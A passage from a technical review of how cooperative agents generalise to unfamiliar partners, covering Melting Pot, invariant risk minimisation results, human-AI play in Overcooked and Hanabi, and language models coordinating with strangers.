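Melting Pot, the test suite of Leibo and colleagues, keeps strangers more strictly separate from training. Each test combines a familiar game with a "background population" of agents that appears only in testing. Designers choose a behaviour for these agents, such as cleaning a river only when others are cleaning it, and train them with rewards for the relevant events, sometimes linking several learned behaviours with simple code. Researchers can train their own agents on the game as much as they like, but not with the background population.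 *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this is meant to isolate the ability to deal with unfamiliar individuals from the ability to deal with an unfamiliar game.

In some tests a few strangers join a group of trained agents, and in others the trained agents are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' customs. Leibo and colleagues found that high scores in self-play often did not carry over to play with strangers. For example, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward learned to cooperate with one another, but unfamiliar players who defected could exploit them.

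The 2023 Melting Pot contest used four games. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, entrants could practise on 22 published scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 new ones. The new scenarios came from the same distribution but varied in details such as the number of strangers and the mix of strangers who reciprocate and strangers who follow a convention, so they tested new combinations more than new kinds of partner.

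The contest also showed that a test with a held-out population doesn't necessarily measure cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner used hand-written rules for each game. It also found that the top entries tended to do well in scenarios that required little cooperation, while some lower-scoring entries cooperated better. One team's hand-written players began a territory game by turning and firing a beam in a set sequence, so any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a stranger. CoMeDi tries to prevent this kind of handshake, which can raise the score in any scenario where several copies of an entry play together. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest on the same principle for agents built from language models.

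Strangers from a different source than the training partners are not always harder to work with. In Villin and colleagues' kitchen experiments, agents trained with a partner population did better on average with Melting Pot's partners than with unseen partners produced by their own training procedure. The difficulty depends on whether a stranger requires a response that the agent has not learned.

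### Coverage or invariance?

Diminishing returns fit both explanations. Gains could shrink because the population comes to include most kinds of partner (coverage), or because the partners already differ enough to show which cues are reliable (invariance). The HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation results don't distinguish between the explanations either, because self-play agents there may already have had a policy that worked with everyone.

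The details of these studies suggest that a wider range of partners helps by covering more of the behaviour an agent may meet in strangers. Charakorn and colleagues' agents got worse when part of the range was missing, even though the number of partners stayed the same and one general strategy would have worked with all of them. PopGen's comparison agents failed with exactly those partners who left them a job they had never had to do. Teiletche and colleagues attribute their worst-case results to the greater chance that a larger population includes a partner resembling any given stranger.

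But neither result rules out invariance. An agent that has never loaded an onion could fail because it lacks that skill, even if it had learned to do whatever its partner leaves undone. PopGen's successes can't show that an agent learned such a rule either, because an "onion-to-pot master" in training is already very similar to the held-out cook who only loads onions.

A better experiment would withhold a whole kind of partner, with kinds defined by the response they require from the agent. Suppose some cooks only load the pot, some only serve, and some share both jobs. One group of agents would train with many loaders and sharers but no servers. These agents would learn to serve by playing with loaders, who leave that job to them, and would practise both jobs with sharers, so they would have every skill the test requires. A comparison group would train with all three kinds, with the same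 total number of partners and training steps. Both groups would then play with servers.

Coverage doesn't guarantee that the first group will work well with servers, and its supporters would expect that group to score well below the comparison group. If the agents had learned to do whatever their partner leaves undone, the two groups should score about the same. Adding more loaders and sharers to the training would show whether more individuals help, and adding other kinds of cook, but still no servers, would show whether more kinds help. Repeating the experiment with loaders or sharers withheld instead would help check whether the result arose only because one kind of partner happened to be easy to work with.

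The test would also have to separate the effect of unfamiliar partners from that of unfamiliar states. A server may stand by an empty pot for a long time, a situation the first group would rarely have seen. Researchers could start some of that group's training games from states recorded with servers, then let the agents continue with loaders or sharers, much as Gessler and colleagues varied starting states. If the agents still failed with servers, missing states would be a less likely explanation. PopGen could make the experiment fairly easy, because each partner comes with a written description and a designer could remove every cook described as only serving. But since a third of the programs' games don't match their descriptions, the designer would also have to check how the remaining cooks play.

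## Does an invariance penalty beat pooled training?

An invariance penalty can beat pooled training by a wide margin when a cue varies in strength between training environments and then reverses in the test. On collections of ordinary photographs and drawings, it has usually done no better and sometimes worse. Almost all of this evidence comes from prediction tasks, so we can only infer what it means for training with partners.

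### Which changes give IRM an advantage

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared pooled training with invariant risk minimisation under different kinds of change. Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, both learn the same predictor from about the same amount of data.

Pooled training and IRM give different results when a spurious feature is an effect of the answer, or when a hidden cause influences both. Pooled training then keeps using the feature however much data it gets, while IRM comes close to the predictor that ignores it. The proof covers linear and polynomial relationships. For a polynomial of degree p and n input variables, the number of environments must grow in proportion to n^p, so doubling the inputs of a quadratic relationship quadruples the number of environments needed.

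Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with pooled training on four versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In one version, they coloured digits at random and then kept mostly those whose colour matched the label. The shape still gave the right label every time, and neither method had a clear advantage. IRM did better in the other three, where the colour depended on the label, on the noise in the label, or on a mixture of the two. When the colour depended on the noise alone, IRM still got 45% of test images wrong, only slightly better than guessing, while pooled training got about 70% wrong.

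Most of Overcooked's cross-play gap comes from unfamiliar states. If the best action in each state stays the same, this is, by analogy, covariate shift, and an invariance penalty is unlikely to help. A penalty is more likely to help with the position cue in the hypothetical kitchen, because where the partner stands and what the agent should do both depend on the partner's plan, which the agent can't see.

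### Unstable cues that look stable together

Even when the training environments differ in the right way, they may not be enough to identify the unstable cues. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which the answer y is +1 or −1. Each feature equals y times a strength, plus Gaussian noise. The strength and noise level are the same in every environment for the stable features but can change for the d_e unstable ones. The predictor receives all the features mixed together, in a way it could in principle undo, and has unlimited data from each environment.

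When the mixture is linear and there are more than d_e environments, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e environments or fewer, some combination of unstable features looks stable, provided that the environments' strengths are linearly independent. Using that combination lowers the training error, so the solution to IRM's optimisation problem includes it.

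To see how this happens, suppose the agent can observe two of its partner's habits, each with noise of variance 1. The table shows how strong a cue each habit is to the right action.

| | First habit | Second habit | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training partner | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second training partner | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stranger | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Each habit is more reliable with one training partner than with the other, so an invariance penalty would discourage using either alone. But their sum is equally reliable with both, so the penalty would not rule it out. Suppose there is also a stable cue that is right 75% of the time with everyone. An agent that combines this cue with the sum chooses the right action about 90% of the time with both training partners, but only 30% of the time with the stranger. An agent that uses only the stable cue would be right 75% of the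 time with all three.

A third training partner could expose the problem. If both of its habits had a strength of 1, the sum would be 2 instead of 1.5, and no combination of habits would look stable with all three partners. But if the third partner were halfway between the first two, with both strengths at 0.75, the sum would again be 1.5 and the problem would stay hidden.

### Why neural networks are harder to protect

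Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove a result for nonlinear predictors, which include neural networks. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and does what pooled training would do everywhere else. In high dimensions, it uses only stable features on nearly every training example, so the penalty is tiny. With 100 unstable features and one choice of the theorem's settings, the predictor departs from the invariant rule on at most about four training examples in a million.

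In an environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls in the second region. If the unstable features also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no real advantage over pooled training in this setting, because IRM works only if the training environments nearly cover the possible ones.

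The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but not that ordinary training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so the predictor can in effect memorise them. Training partners may well meet this condition. An agent that recognises its training partners could respond to stable cues with each of them and fall back on habits with anyone it doesn't recognise. The memory that helps an agent adapt could therefore also help it pass an invariance test without learning an invariant rule.

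### A two-bit problem that defeats IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, X1 for the digit's shape and X2 for its colour. The answer Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 matches Y 90% of the time in every environment. X2 differs from Y with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and Y.

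A fully invariant predictor ignores colour and predicts 0.8 when X1 is +1 and −0.8 when it is −1, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. IRMv1 requires only that rescaling all the predictions wouldn't reduce the error in any environment. Let a be the prediction when both bits are +1, and b the prediction when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1. By symmetry, flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction. Rescaling then doesn't help if

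a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for every value. Comparing the terms with and without β shows that either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the predictor is either the fully invariant one or one that always predicts zero. If a + b = 1.25, then a and b are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. The predictors in this second case use colour, but adding more environments of this kind cannot rule them out.

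| Predictor | a | b | Error, β = 0.2 | Error, β = 0.25 | Error in test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the solution in the last row because it has a lower training error than the fully invariant predictor. This solution is slightly too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two mistakes cancel when all the predictions are rescaled together. It does worse than pooled training when colour is reversed in the test, and raising λ makes the problem worse.

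All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers because shape is the stronger cue, so the failure is in their confidence. This might not harm an agent that only has to choose between two actions, but it could harm one that compares expected returns.

The problem also depends on the training environments. The fully invariant predictor does best if the average β is between 0.29 and 0.71. This suggests adding some training partners with whom the unstable cue often fails, because adding more with whom it usually works would leave the wrong solution in place.

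Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on images with these proportions. With one network, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test error, so IRMv1's predicted disadvantage did not appear. The disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did much better than pooled training across random settings.

Defenders of IRM can answer that the two-bit problem counts against the shortcut in IRMv1, since full invariance solves it. Kamath and colleagues also prove that two environments are almost always enough for full invariance if there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities vary smoothly (strictly, analytically) from one environment to the next. For inputs with infinitely many values, such as the noisy habits in the earlier example, their proof requires a continuous range of environments.

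Another difficulty is that frequencies observed in real data never match exactly across environments, even if the underlying ones do. In one example, Kamath and colleagues changed the frequency with which shape was wrong from 0.25 in all three environments to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and made similarly small changes for colour. The only predictor that then satisfied the strict version of IRMv1's condition was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one.

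### DomainBed

The choice of λ mattered a great deal in the best-known comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for methods that train on several sources of images and face a new one. It initially covered nine methods, including pooled training and IRM, and seven data sets. Two of the data sets were altered versions of MNIST, and the others included photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers held out each source in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

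They picked the best settings in three ways, and the table gives the resulting test accuracy in per cent.

| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, pooled | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, pooled | All seven, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training sources | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| One training source held out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Images from the test source | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

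No method beat pooled training by more than a point on average. IRM was ahead only when the researchers tuned it on the test source, which a designer facing unknown data can't do. That lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, and IRM was about 1.8 points behind on the other six data sets.

The same issue affects the original Colored MNIST result. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by its accuracy on the test data but did not tune pooled training in the same way. The 50-point advantage therefore shows what IRMv1 can do with good settings, but not how to find them. Images held out from the training environments are a poor guide for choosing settings, because a network that relies on colour also does well on them.

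Later versions of the comparison gave similar results. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that pooled training averaged 63.3% over five of the data sets and IRM averaged 61.6%. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where pooled training scored 40.9% and IRM scored 33.9%.

IRM's defenders can fairly reply that most of DomainBed's data sets don't pose the problem IRM is meant to solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves say that, apart from Colored MNIST, changing the source alters the images but probably not their correct labels. That is close to covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues predict no advantage for IRM. The comparison is still strong evidence against using IRM by default when nobody knows what kind of change to expect.

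### Newer penalties

Risk extrapolation, in the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, penalises the variance of the errors. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + λ · variance of R_e(f) across environments

Invariance penalties have scored close to pooled training in DomainBed. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies of 85.5% for pooled training, 84.9% for risk extrapolation and 83.5% for IRM on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections, it lists 77.5% for pooled training, 78.3% for risk extrapolation and 78.5% for IRM. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports only 20% to 22% for all three methods on Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, and 59.9% for its own method.

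Risk extrapolation has done better elsewhere. In *RMBRec* (2026), a product recommender, the environments were different kinds of user behaviour. The system did better with each of the three penalties the researchers tried than with none, and risk extrapolation helped most.

Equal errors would be an awkward goal with partners, because even an agent that responds perfectly to everyone will earn less with a clumsy cook than with a skilled one. Even in the earlier two-input example, the stable rule has errors of 10 and 20 in the two training environments, while the pooled rule's errors are nearly equal. A penalty on the difference would therefore favour the pooled rule, which is the wrong one. Equalising regret, which Villin and colleagues used to set their training mix, might avoid this problem.

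P-IRM, a 2023 method, relaxes IRM by requiring invariance across only some of the training environments. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) lists it among IRM's extensions and adds that later research has challenged the assumption behind the whole family. With P-IRM, a designer could group partners by convention and look for stable cues within each group, so that one rule wouldn't have to fit partners who need different responses. The agent would still have to work out which group a stranger belongs to.

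*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties often fail because they raise the training error too much. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as a limit on the training error allows. This seems sensible when several predictors fit the training data equally well. But in Colored MNIST the stable rule has a higher training error than the colour rule, so a strict limit would exclude the rule IRM is meant to find.

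*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) found that researchers had mostly trained these methods on large batches, although smaller ones worked better. They had also tested on too narrow a set of environments, which can make a predictor look invariant when it isn't. The paper proposed a new version of IRM Games that yields a single predictor instead of an average of several, and reported consistent improvements over the existing versions on seven data sets. The concern about testing also applies to partners, because doing well with one held-out partner is weak evidence that an agent's behaviour is stable.

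Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, used a second network to set λ. They trained it to maximise the penalty while training the predictor to minimise the total objective. One version also penalises the size of the slope in a way that is less dominated by large values. Compared with ordinary IRM, this version raised accuracy from 76.3% to 79.5% at recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, and from 82.6% to 84.4% at predicting who earned more than $50,000. On house prices, it reduced the average squared error from 0.46 to 0.34. The improvements are fairly consistent, but the comparisons leave out pooled training, so they can't show whether the new method beats it.

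### Text with planted shortcuts

The best recent evidence for IRM comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They created misleading cues in collections of book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one set-up, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and inserted none in the test data. In another, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they inserted no words but selected examples so that an existing feature matched the label.

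IRMv1 beat pooled training in all nine combinations of text and set-up, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on new text from the training distribution. Both methods used the same fixed language model to turn text into numbers and trained only a linear layer on top, so the difference came from the training objective. This design also avoids the nonlinear failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe.

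IRM succeeded in the selection set-up with book reviews, but Ahuja and colleagues found no advantage when they selected digits by colour. This is probably because a digit's shape always determined its label in their experiment. The text of a book review doesn't determine whether readers found it helpful, so selecting examples can change the best prediction for a given text.

Grunenwald and colleagues also review earlier work on language, which found little benefit when the environments were natural categories such as genres, and better results when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias. Self-play partners that differ only in their random seed are more like genres, since nobody chose them to expose a particular cue. CoMeDi's deliberately incompatible conventions are closer to environments built around a known bias, although CoMeDi's designers weren't trying to separate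 stable cues from unstable ones.

The reversed test favours IRM, but a fair comparison has to include it because IRM was designed for that situation. Lopez-Paz argues more generally that a model of how the data arise may have a higher training error than one that uses spurious correlations. Lower accuracy in familiar conditions therefore isn't a reason to reject a predictor meant for unfamiliar ones.

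A larger benchmark offers only indirect evidence, because it did not test IRM. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. Specialised methods usually improved only slightly on pooled training, and no method was best throughout. The gains were sometimes larger, as in diagnosing motor faults, where a specialised method scored 78.2% against 69.9% for pooled training.

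### What if the agent already has the right features?

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) tested how much an agent gains from ignoring spurious features altogether. The test used CartPole, in which an agent keeps a pole upright by moving a cart left or right and scores up to 500. Four numbers describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight more that hinted at the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. One agent received all twelve numbers and the other only the original four.

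| Pole | Four features, training | Four features, test | Twelve features, training | Twelve features, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

The agent with twelve features did far worse in every test than in training, while the other agent did just as well. But with the heavy pole, leaving out the hints reduced the training score from 490 to 346, so an agent would have done better using the hints in a setting where they kept working.

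The experiment shows how valuable the right features are, but it does not test whether a penalty can find them, because the researchers removed the spurious ones by hand. Removing features by hand is rarely possible with partners. A cook's position may be a misleading sign of what to do next and still be essential for avoiding a collision. The experiment also had no second agent. Invariant Policy Optimization is still the closer test because it tries to learn stable features.

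### How many partners would be enough?

No one has tested these thresholds with partners, so any number is an inference from the linear theory. If partners differ in ten independent habits, Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires at least eleven suitably varied partners. If there were also one stable cue, the original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues would require at least 22. Fictitious Co-Play used 32 training runs, more than either number, but the partners from separate runs may not be varied enough. If each run settled at random on one of eleven equally common sets of habits, a designer would need about 33 runs on average to collect them all.

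Near-copies add little even when they technically count as different partners. In the example with two habits, suppose a third partner's first habit had a strength of 1.01 instead of 1, and its second stayed at 0.5. The sum would be 1.51 instead of 1.5, and the agent would need about 40,000 independent observations of each partner before that difference was as large as its standard error. If both of the third partner's habits had a strength of 1, about 16 observations of each partner would be enough. A half-trained copy of the first partner might also be useful. If both of its habits were half as strong, the sum would drop to 0.75, and the agent would quickly see that the sum isn't stable.

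Real agents could need many more than eleven partners, because their networks are nonlinear and a kitchen has far more than ten cues. But a penalty may help even when the conditions for a guarantee are not met. For example, Invariant Policy Optimization beat pooled training with two domains and 1,000 distractor numbers.

Even a large population can fail to expose an unstable cue. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. For example, a cue that fails only with servers would have looked stable across Teiletche and colleagues' 20 self-play partners.

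A designer would also need partners for choosing λ. If these came from the same procedure as the training partners, the unstable cues would work with them too, and the λ that scored best would often be close to 0, which is pooled training. The partners for choosing λ would therefore have to come from a different source, and those for the final test from a third.

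## Does practice with simulated partners carry over to people, language models and hostile opponents?

Most of the strangers so far have been programs built for the same game, often by methods similar to those that produced the training partners. People, language models and opponents that try to beat an agent may behave differently. Practice with simulated partners helps agents play with people, though researchers disagree about whether it should include recordings of human play. Such practice offers little protection against an opponent that searches for weaknesses. Language models are a separate case, because most of the models tested learned from text and never practised with a population of partners.

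### Training with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of the five standard Overcooked kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained an imitation model on each half to predict what a person would do in a given state. They used one model as a training partner and the other as a test partner. When paired with the test model, agents trained through self-play or together in a population struggled to match even a plain imitation model. The agent that had practised with the first model did much better.

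Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' rigid behaviour, which the test model couldn't do. In Coordination Ring, for example, a self-play agent usually played as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

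The human model may have helped because it behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, which probably led the agent into more states, and not because it imitated people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result, partly because a planning program that can act in any state also did badly with the test model. But Gessler and colleagues later traced most of the cross-play gap in the same kitchens to unfamiliar states, which makes this explanation more plausible. An agent trained with an equally random partner that didn't imitate people would have been a useful comparison.

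### Sampling new partners from a generative model

Strouse and colleagues trained their Fictitious Co-Play agent without human data, and it outscored an agent trained with a human model. This result challenged the case for using human data. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches again in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* and found a way to combine them.

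Their method, GAMMA, trains a generative model on recorded games. An encoder compresses one player's behaviour in a game into a code z of 16 numbers. A decoder then predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far. To create a new partner, the designer draws a random z and lets the decoder play. The agent maximises its average return over these partners:

maximise over π: E_z [ J(π, μ_z) ]

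Here μ_z is the partner with code z. Because z can vary continuously, the model can produce partners between the recorded ones. The recordings can come from people or from a simulated population. When there are many simulated games but only a few human ones, GAMMA can train the model on the simulated games, then adjust it to the human ones and draw codes near the average human code.

Eighty people played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen has both onions and tomatoes, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table gives the average scores. "Direct" agents trained with the original partners, and "generated" agents trained with partners sampled from a model of the original partners' play.

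| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum Entropy Population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

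Generated partners helped in seven of the eight comparisons, although the gain from 76 to 81 could easily be due to chance. They could not supply a strategy missing from the recordings. CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, and neither did the agent trained with partners generated from their games.

Whether human data helped depended on the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained directly with the human model scored 54, while the agent trained with the best simulated population scored 76. In Multi-strategy Counter, the human-model agent scored 85 and the population-trained agent scored 64. The low scores for Fictitious Co-Play don't refute the earlier result of Strouse and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play runs and the original study used 32.

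The agent that combined both sources had the highest average in each kitchen. It clearly beat the best direct method in Counter Circuit, but its lead over the agent trained directly with the human model in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

### Do designers need human data in Hanabi?

Hanabi is a harder test because success depends on what players take a hint to mean. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial stand-ins for human players, called human proxies, from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. They released only 3,079 of these games, so that entrants to the challenge would have to work with little human data. Entrants can't download the proxies, and each entry gets 1,000 test games with them.

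Imitation alone produced fragile players. When two copies of an imitation model played together, they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11% to 18% of two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training the models with reinforcement learning, while penalising departures from the imitation model. The training loss was

(1 − λ) · (reinforcement learning loss) + λ · KL(imitation model, proxy)

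where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 with copies of themselves and almost never scored zero. In recorded human games, their preferred move matched the person's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitation models' did. They also gave hints about as often as people do.

The table shows how other agents did with the two-player proxies.

| Method | Used human games? | Mean score | Median score |
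|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation model | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

The best method, Off-Belief Learning, used no human data. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they followed no private convention, so the agent at first takes hints literally. Further rounds of training build on that interpretation.

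Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, even with 144 frozen partners from 36 training runs, but this result comes from a single trained agent. It may have done worse because Hanabi partners differ in what their hints mean, not just in the states they lead to.

This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to play well with human-like partners without human data, but it doesn't show that human data are useless. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent as a best response to an imitation model based on all the two-player games, and the agent averaged 22.59, more than Off-Belief Learning. Its test was easier because the proxies it played with imitate the same games. The result still suggests that the small size of the public data set held the other data-based methods back.

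*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports tests with real Hanabi players of varied skill. Two agents trained with human data scored higher with this mix of strangers than human experts did. The experts scored higher than the agents when their partners were also experts, but the groups were small.

Human data therefore seem most valuable when people use strategies that simulated training doesn't produce, as with the tomatoes in Multi-strategy Counter. An agent can do well without human data when simulation covers the main strategies or the training method discourages private conventions. For example, Zhang and colleagues' CECP used no human recordings but outperformed several population methods when paired with people.

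### Why a model of a person is an imperfect test partner

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model of human play instead. Such a model can give a misleading ranking of agents even if it predicts individual actions fairly well.

A test with simulated partners may cover too little of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people with models fitted to their play in three Overcooked kitchens, measuring each player's share of the soups delivered and of the onions put in the pot. The models did not reproduce the full range of ways people divided the work, so an agent could pass a test with these models and still fail with people who divide the work in an unusual way.

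Small errors also matter because they change which states come next. The imitation models that Carroll and colleagues built sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck model take a random action. They also tested a program that planned its moves using a model of its human partner. It did well when that model was an exact copy of its test partner, but it got caught in loops when the model had been fitted to the other half of the recordings of human play. Success with an imitation is therefore weak evidence of success with a person, since swapping one imitation for another can cause this kind of failure.

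People learn during play, unlike most of these models. Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over successive games, and about half the participants said they were new to Overcooked. A person may learn to compensate for an agent's faults, which can make a poor agent look better than it does with a fixed model. This is one reason to ask people about their partner as well as recording the score. Jha and colleagues, for example, found that people rated CEC best at adapting to them but scored higher with E3T.

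Testing with a model can also favour agents that trained with a similar model. Liang and colleagues trained an agent on simulated and human games. It did not do much better than an agent trained directly with an imitation model when each played with a held-out imitation model, but it scored 91 to the other agent's 54 with people in Counter Circuit.

The Hanabi proxies avoid some of these problems. They learned from far more data, and they take the history of the game into account, so they can respond to a partner's unexpected move. But all their training games come from players who follow one family of conventions, known as H-Group. People who learned Hanabi elsewhere may play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need validation in games with people.

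### Language models as strangers to one another

Agents in Overcooked usually start from random play, but language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about how people cooperate, and they can play a new game as soon as they are given its description. This could give them shared expectations without any practice together.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes an early test, the 2024 Concordia contest. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of social situation in which the players' interests partly conflicted, such as merchants haggling over prices or workers deciding whether to strike. The organisers then tested the agents in new scenarios with unfamiliar co-players.

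Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible. Only five clearly beat the organisers' baseline agent. Agents had particular difficulty in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that their agents had become too specialised.

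Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it. This made the contest fair, but the model was small even in 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in November 2026. One of their nine games was a version of the cat-and-dog game that Forkel and colleagues used. In this version, Alice can show Bob the animal, but she then loses 5 of the 10 points for a correct guess. With an unfamiliar partner she should still show it, because the light signal, which loses her no points, has no agreed meaning.

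Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners. Gemini 3 Pro still chose "light on" for a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. Each described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, solved the problem by showing the animal. GPT-5.2 showed the animal in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was a copy of itself. It then switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell which one it was.

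GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the nine games. Newer models had mixed results in the cat-and-dog game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2, so the finding still applied to some models released in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but these results give no reason to assume that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

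Models coordinated better when Hayler and colleagues gave them all the same short, written set of general principles for coordinating. In the cat-and-dog game, the models then consistently chose the safe option and scored 5. This approach fits zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, but it would not help a model whose partner had never seen the principles.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models that knew they were playing with copies of themselves. In most types of two-player game, copies scored above the Nash equilibrium benchmark without communicating. They were much less reliable in teams, and some models scored below the benchmark in games where the players had to choose different actions. Larger models were not consistently better. Even good results with copies would be weak evidence of how a model plays with strangers, since two copies can share a habit that another model lacks.

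Language models have looked more compatible in Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current. When two different models played together, their score fell between the scores each got with its own copies. Self-play agents in Hanabi do far worse with strangers. Language models may be more compatible in Hanabi than in the cat-and-dog game because a Hanabi hint has a literal meaning that any model can understand, while the light in the cat-and-dog game has none. However, Hayler and colleagues report similar failures in a simplified version of Hanabi.

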